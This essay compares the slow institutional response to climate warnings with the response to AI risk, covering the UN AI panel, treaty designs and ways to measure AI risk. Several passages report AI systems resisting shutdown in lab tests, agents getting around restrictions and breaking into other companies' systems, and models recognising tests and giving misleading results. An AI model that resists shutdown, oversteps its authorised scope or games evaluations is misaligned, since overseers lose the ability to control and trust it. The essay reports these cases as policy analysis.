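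The same thing happens within a single author's work. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* picks out passages that resemble present concerns about AI, but nobody picks out Wiener's hunch, in his U.S. News interview, that within a decade or so computers would store their memories in substances like genes. Other experts' forecasts were no easier to judge. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1964 Burck found him standing by the prediction. Open Philanthropy (2016) interprets Simon's remarks from the same talk to mean that he also expected highly general AI within a few decades. An official who believed Simon would have been badly wrong about the timing, whatever one thinks of the danger.

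The choice of 1988 as the end point matters as much. The climate warning got its panel that year, so a comparison that stops there is bound to favour the climate warning. Neither warning had an intergovernmental body in 1987, and both had one by 2026. If the comparison stopped in 1966 and included every kind of warning about machines, the machine warnings would have had a commission with 24 researchers and the climate warning an appendix by five scientists.

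### What climate scientists had by 1975

All this makes the contrast look weaker but does not remove it. By 1975 Keeling had shown carbon dioxide rising from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 331. Governments were paying for his measurements and for computer models of the climate, and the American president's advisers and the National Academy had both published assessments. The fear of losing control of machines had no such measurements, models, government funding or official assessments behind it, and a reader could have noticed this at the time, without hindsight.

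The official reviews of AI from these years dealt with other questions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had produced disappointing results, and funding fell. Researchers tried the same year to forecast AI's effects on society, as described in Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, and foresaw that computing would become extremely cheap. Turing had admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on thinking machines. Burden et al. (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, quote this remark and describe most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative. An official who gave more money to carbon dioxide research than to research on controlling machines in 1975 was therefore following the evidence.

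Machine intelligence offered things to measure before any dangerous machine existed. The danger from carbon dioxide did not yet exist in 1957 either, and Keeling measured the gas because it would increase before the harm appeared. Wiener mentioned friends who expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and a program called Belle earned an American master's rating in 1983, 23 years after Wiener wrote. Anyone could have charted the rise in chess ratings over that time. The usual objection, that nobody could have gathered evidence without a dangerous machine to study, is largely true for Turing's and Good's warnings, because nobody could run tests on a machine cleverer than any human being.

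The reply is weaker still against Wiener, who worried about machines that people already had or would have soon. In 1979 and 1980, faults in American warning computers produced false reports of a Soviet missile attack. Officers had time to check the reports against other evidence, and Wiener feared that people would lose that time. Learning programs could also fail in the way he described. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote a program called Eurisko, which rated its own rules by how useful they had been. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a creator of other successful rules. Researchers could have studied such failures on a modest scale by then, and arguably in 1960, using Samuel's checkers player.

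Such a programme would still have had no theory for converting a chess rating into a chance of losing control, whereas physicists could convert a rise in carbon dioxide into degrees of warming, with a wide margin of error. Samuel could therefore have accepted every measurement of machine ability and still denied that there was any danger.

It is unreasonable to blame governments for not creating an IPCC for machines in 1988. A fairer criticism is that a few researchers would have cost very little, and hardly anyone asked for the money. Revelle asked Congress to fund measurements, whereas Wiener asked people to use their imagination and Good suggested an association that nobody seems to have started.

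### Counting the years to the UN AI panel

The length of the delay for AI depends on the starting date, as it does for the climate. The table counts each AI interval to March 2026, when the UN AI panel first met, and compares it with the interval from a similar climate warning to 1988.

| Start for AI | Years to 2026 | Similar climate warning | Years to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951, Turing's lecture | 75 | 1938, Callendar's paper | 50 |
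| 1965, Good's article | 61 | 1953, Plass's talk | 35 |
| 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | 12 | No close match | |
| 2023, joint statement by AI researchers and company heads | 3 | 1985, Villach meeting | 3 |

How slowly governments appear to have responded to the danger of AI depends on which warning is counted as the first. They ignored it for most of a century if the count starts with Turing, but were as prompt as they were after Villach if it starts in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The delay falls between these if it is measured from 2014, when a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide public. The book was still one man's argument, though other researchers were working on the problem by then.

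A starting date of 2016 would be more comparable to Johnson's 1965 report. That October, a White House report on AI discussed the long-term danger of superintelligent machines and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. The UN AI panel came ten years later, whereas the IPCC came 23 years after Johnson's report, so by this count the response to AI was faster. But the 2016 report played down the danger, while Johnson's advisers feared that changes in the climate could be harmful, so it is doubtful that the 2016 report counts as a warning.

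In the table's pairs, individuals who warned about machines waited about 25 years longer for a panel than those who warned about carbon dioxide. All of that extra time passed before experts made a joint appeal. It took 47 years to get from Callendar to Villach and 72 from Turing to the 2023 statement, and in both cases the panel came three years later. The pairs are a matter of judgement, and if Turing were matched with Arrhenius instead, the machine warning would have led to a panel faster. But if the pairs are roughly right, governments treated the two groups of experts much alike, and the long delay over machines arose mostly because researchers took longer to persuade one another.

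## What the climate record implies for AI institutions

People who worried about AI were citing the climate record by 2013, ten years before any government announced an AI safety institute. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked whether political and business leaders could be trusted to cope with human-level AI. The post listed climate change among the issues that leaders had failed to handle wisely, along with the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. It also gave climate change as a reason for hope, because people were devoting large resources to limiting it. Both can be true, since those resources may still be too small to contain the danger.

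The researcher also posted extracts, mostly without analysis, from books that might help with the question. One was Daniel Yergin's history of energy, *The Quest*, which describes the paragraph that Revelle taped into the 1957 paper. Yergin thinks Revelle was reflecting on an interesting problem rather than warning anyone, so readers of the discussion could have learned that the most famous climate warning was not really a warning. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, the researcher answered the question about leaders with "probably not".

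MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policymakers had dealt with earlier dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six ways a past case might resemble the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work. The danger might come at an unpredictable time, and people might have little experience of it. Dealing with it might require difficult cooperation between countries and a lot of careful preparation. Policymakers would have strong personal reasons to succeed, and the stakes would be global.

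MIRI concluded that the climate case probably teaches little about AI. It expected warming to do much less damage than AI, mostly to poor people in poor countries, so leaders had less to fear for themselves. But a personal stake motivates leaders only if they believe in the danger, and a minister who doubts that AI could escape control will worry little about it. MIRI's own comparison with the 2008 financial crisis also suggests that a personal stake is not enough, since the crash hurt many powerful people who had failed to prevent it. The findings were preliminary, and MIRI dated concern about the climate only from the early 1970s, which leaves out the 1965 report. The climate record is more useful as evidence of what institutions can do than of how frightened leaders behave.

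### The UN AI panel

World leaders decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and the report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The resolution excludes military uses, so the panel can't consider one of Wiener's main examples, the machine that learns to fight from war games.

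The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a vote on appointing the panel's members in February 2026. According to the Inquirer, Secretary-General António Guterres had selected the members from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and a related forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

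The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, while the IPCC took nearly two years to produce its first assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. That finding is the closest to what Turing and Good feared, but the report gives it little space and also covers farming, schools, jobs and minority languages, so the panel is only partly a response to their warnings.

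Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution allows the Dialogue up to two days a year to exchange views, and its co-chairs write a summary. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in the first summary, published in September, the co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The panel will present its next report at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. A Reuters article in The Standard describes that report as more comprehensive.

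The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than the first pair. They must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results of these talks will go to a wider United Nations review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Independence from governments

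The two panels have similar names and the same rule against prescribing policy, but governments are much less involved in the newer panel's work.

| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | 40 experts |
| Choice of experts | Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects them | The secretary-general proposes a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
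| Approval of the summary | Government delegates, line by line | The experts themselves |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |
| Original role in a treaty | To consider what one might contain | None |
| Related talks | UNFCCC, which can adopt binding agreements | Global Dialogue, which cannot |

Governments argued about this independence while drafting the resolution. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and have more say in choosing experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States insisted on an intergovernmental body for the climate.

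Because governments don't have to approve its reports, the panel can publish every year and include findings that some governments dislike. But it gives up the influence over governments that the IPCC gains by having their delegates approve its summaries. Governments could dismiss the panel's findings, as the U.S. Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report. The panel also has to rely on existing United Nations resources and donations.

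The panel's independence from companies is less complete. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests but doesn't prohibit them. Excluding everyone who works for a developer would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also exclude some of the few people with inside knowledge of the most advanced systems. The resolution doesn't specify how the panel should settle disagreements. Before the panel first met, the British delegate urged it to agree on procedures and publish them.

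Some researchers think a panel that summarises evidence isn't enough. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, written before the UN panel was formed, distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it and reaching a consensus on what it means. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best source for synthesis. Governments commissioned this series at a summit in Britain in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the series, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the report and the panel may largely repeat each other.

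To build consensus, Bommasani wants AI researchers to copy parts of the IPCC's process at NeurIPS, their largest conference. IPCC authors argue until they agree, and where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms. NeurIPS, with more than 16,000 people, is more open than a panel of 40, but it depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani credits the IPCC with materially improving climate outcomes, but nobody has measured that effect. His case would be stronger if he relied instead on the better-documented point that governments now argue much less about the basic facts of warming.

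### The response to AI in late 2026

By late 2026, the response to AI had reached four of the five levels, though most of it was recent and much of it voluntary.

| Level | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Summits, heads of government, front pages | Agreement on which danger matters most |
| Study | UN AI panel, International AI Safety Report, tests by safety institutes | Accepted methods for measuring risk |
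| Institution | The same bodies, the Global Dialogue, EU and state laws | An international body that can set limits |
| Action | Safety tests, restricted releases, pauses by developers | A duty on all leading developers to stop when a system is unsafe |
| Effect | Unknown | Any estimate of harm avoided |

Public attention goes mainly to dangers other than loss of control. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 64 per cent of people worried about losing jobs and 27 per cent about AI escaping control. The essay also reports that the loudest applause at the Geneva Dialogue was for a call to act on AI's effects on children. In the 1960s, too, the fear that led to a commission was of unemployment.

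Some of the rules are binding. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could begin fining their developers in August 2026. California's SB 53 covers the largest developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European and Californian rules largely leave open how developers should assess the risks. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, and experts don't agree on what those are.

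President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the Paris Agreement, the accord relies on promises, but the Paris Agreement at least requires governments to report on theirs.

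OpenAI, a developer, has taken the most direct action. In September 2026 it said it was pausing work on its most capable models, including training, after its agents got around restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No international institution required either decision.

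It is harder to say whether OpenAI was heeding the old warnings. A company might shelve a product that goes beyond its instructions simply because customers wouldn't want it. But developers test for this behaviour partly because researchers spent years warning about it. A pause by one developer is also limited, because it doesn't stop competitors and the developer can end it at any time.

### Whether an institution has to come first

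Guterres makes the main argument for starting with a scientific body. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," he says on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. In his speech to the panel's first meeting, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, he expected its work to help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to solutions.

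The climate record partly supports this, since the IPCC was most useful to governments that distrusted foreign experts or had few of their own. Many governments need similar help with AI. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

But governments can act without an international panel. They limited CFCs without one, and the EU passed its AI Act before the UN panel existed. The governments that most need the panel's advice have the least control over AI. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Both can hire their own experts, and the United States has already rejected the panel.

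A panel is a cheap way to inform the other governments, some of which can still restrict what companies sell in their markets. Governments have no reason to delay national laws until the panel has reported.

### Whether the new bodies relieve the pressure to act

Dimitrov's theory of empty institutions suggests that governments may use the panel and the Dialogue to avoid doing more. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says that companies keep releasing more powerful systems ever more quickly despite the talk about governing them, and blames this partly on the world's poor record of collective action, especially on the climate. This shows that the talk has achieved little, but not that it prevented something better.

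The Dialogue is the more likely of the two UN bodies to be empty. Like the Forum on Forests, it brings delegates together every year and has no power to make rules. Governments asked the panel for reports, by contrast, and it has begun to deliver them. It is less clear whether governments meant the Dialogue to achieve nothing. The founding resolution's vagueness doesn't prove that they did, since Oweke attributes it to their failure to agree on anything more detailed. The American objection, like the American withdrawal from the UNFCCC, is evidence against an intent to create an empty body.

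The voluntary White House accord is more likely to have relieved pressure for a law, because a company or official facing demands for one can answer that the industry has already agreed to controls. But the accord made things worse only if Congress would probably have passed a law without it, and anyone who believes that should be able to name the bill and its supporters.

*Notes from the other existential risk* doubts that there is enough public pressure to relieve. According to the essay, climate campaigners were wrong to expect a big enough crisis to force governments to act. It draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and new ideas at the same time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to the essay, people were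 shocked, then reassured that the developers had switched off the safeguards for the test, and then news coverage turned to other subjects.

This is a little too gloomy about crises. The ozone hole probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, without a mass movement comparable to the later climate strikes. But by 1985 governments already had a convention, scientists who could explain the cause, and a short list of chemicals to limit. An institution can make use of a crisis if it has a proposal ready, and the Dialogue could prepare one if its members wanted to.

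### Whether AI moves too fast

The UN panel calls the problem of speed an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years instead of decades or centuries.

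The difference in pace is very large. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate it grows between three and eight times in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

Fossil emissions have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1988, a rate that doubles them in about 47 years. If AI reports came out every six years, like the IPCC's, the length of the tasks AI systems can do would grow more than a thousandfold between reports, even at the slower rate. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, and a system that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous in proportion. But a panel that reports once a year will describe systems that developers have already replaced. This is a good reason for the short briefs that the UN panel has started to publish between its annual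 reports.

In *After Paris*, the policy analyst Jared Perlo (2025) concludes that governments should start negotiating over AI before scientists agree. The climate conferences began in 1995, about six years before he thinks the scientific consensus was very strong, and took 21 meetings to reach the Paris Agreement. He wants a draft agreement on AI ready in case severe risks become concrete. His history is slightly unfair, since the negotiators of the 1990s already had an IPCC assessment that projected serious warming. Scientists agree less about AI. Perlo quotes Bengio, who thinks AI might threaten human existence, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who dismisses the idea.

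The best objection is that a rule made too early may be badly wrong. Johnson's automation commission found most of the alarm about jobs mistaken, and a government that had restricted computers in 1964 would have given up a great deal for nothing. Rules on AI can also become outdated quickly. In its treaty proposal, the campaign group PauseAI would regulate systems that its members expect to be more capable than GPT-4, a 2023 model that developers have long since surpassed.

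One way around the dilemma is to change who must supply the evidence. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who campaign for a treaty, want developers to show that a system is safe before they may continue. Under such a rule, a lack of evidence would delay the developer instead of the regulation. Climate policy, by contrast, mostly let power companies keep burning coal while governments looked for proof of harm.

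A strict burden of proof could amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The UN panel says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and giving misleading results. Whether people accept a ban will depend on how great they think the danger is, so the proposal still requires a judgement about how likely the harm is.

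The speed of AI development may also leave less time for solutions to improve. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* offers encouragement by pointing out that few of today's climate remedies were practical when people first saw the problem. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now. Methods for controlling AI could improve in the same way, but solar panels had half a century to improve.

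### Whether design decides the outcome

Many proposals for an AI treaty are based on the assumption that climate agreements failed because governments designed them badly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and suggests another treaty. Under it, any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing would need audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would thus include a trigger and a consequence, both of which the UNFCCC lacked in 1992.

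A treaty also needs a way to persuade countries to join and stay. Under one plan in the review, by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify countries for their oversight of AI. Members could then refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries and to sell those countries specialised chips. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked in a similar way.

Trade measures might work because, as the UN panel notes, a small number of countries control critical parts of the supply of AI chips, but the United States is one of them. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol had more to lose from trade restrictions than its members did. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, though, members that banned its products would lose access to many of the best AI systems, and might lift the ban before the United States joined.

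Stoddard and colleagues make much the same objection about the climate talks. The design of an agreement can keep it from falling apart and make it easier to strengthen later, but it cannot secure the consent of a government strong enough to refuse. For AI, the first requirement is therefore probably an understanding between the United States and China.

Such an understanding between the United States and China would cover much more of the AI problem than of the climate problem. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power the panel counted, but produce a little under half of the world's fossil emissions. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be easier to govern because it has a handful of leading developers, whereas the climate has billions of emitters. In this respect AI is closer to CFCs. One disadvantage, according to Perlo, is that the two countries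 treat AI as a matter of national security more than they ever did emissions. The number of developers may also grow. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quoted in the essay, expect this to make controls on development less practical, and want societies to prepare for harmful uses as well.

### What to measure instead of emissions

AI has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate negotiators can argue about who should cut emissions because they agree on what a tonne is. A tonne warms the planet by about the same amount wherever people emit it, and physicists can convert tonnes into degrees, with a margin of error.

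The most popular candidate is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to create a model. For many language models, a common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Governments can check this more easily than most things about AI, because training at that scale takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable.

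But Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a factor of 10,000. The model in the example would exceed Trager's threshold of 10²⁴ but fall below 10²⁵, where the EU's extra duties start. Nobody has a formula for converting calculations into harm that could settle which threshold is right.

The compute needed for a given ability also changes as methods improve. Suppose it halves each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today will need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ will no longer cover it. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months. That would be very hard under a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

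Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to the harm itself. A developer can test whether a model helps people break into computers or make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which cannot do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, while one that can answer questions about biology may still not enable a beginner to make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a trial comparing beginners who have the model's help with beginners who don't, but trials like this are slow, and new models appear every few months.

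Engineers in other industries go further and estimate the risk directly. Since a study of nuclear reactors in 1975, they have broken possible accidents into steps and multiplied the chances of each. The method could be applied to a cyberattack. Suppose 20 groups attempt one each year, 1 in 10 gets into the target, and 1 in 20 of those causes serious damage:

20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 attacks a year

That is one every ten years. If an AI system doubled the chance of success at both steps, the figure would rise to 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. A government could then set a limit on the added risk. This would be much closer to an emissions target than a limit on compute is.

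For AI, however, the inputs are mostly guesses. If the experts' estimate for each of the two steps could be three times too high or too low, the answer ranges from about one attack in 90 years to nearly one a year. Jackson and colleagues add that the method works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, as they can for a reactor, and that nobody can do this for AI systems with many uses in unpredictable settings. Their workshop of 22 experts ended with a list of open questions about how to build such models and who should check them.

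These measures are best used for separate purposes. A regulator can use compute to choose which developers to examine, and tests to help decide what to allow. Estimates of risk might one day show whether the rules are working. None provides a target like net zero emissions, because few governments want to reduce AI as such. Most want more AI with less danger, and they have not agreed on how to measure the danger.
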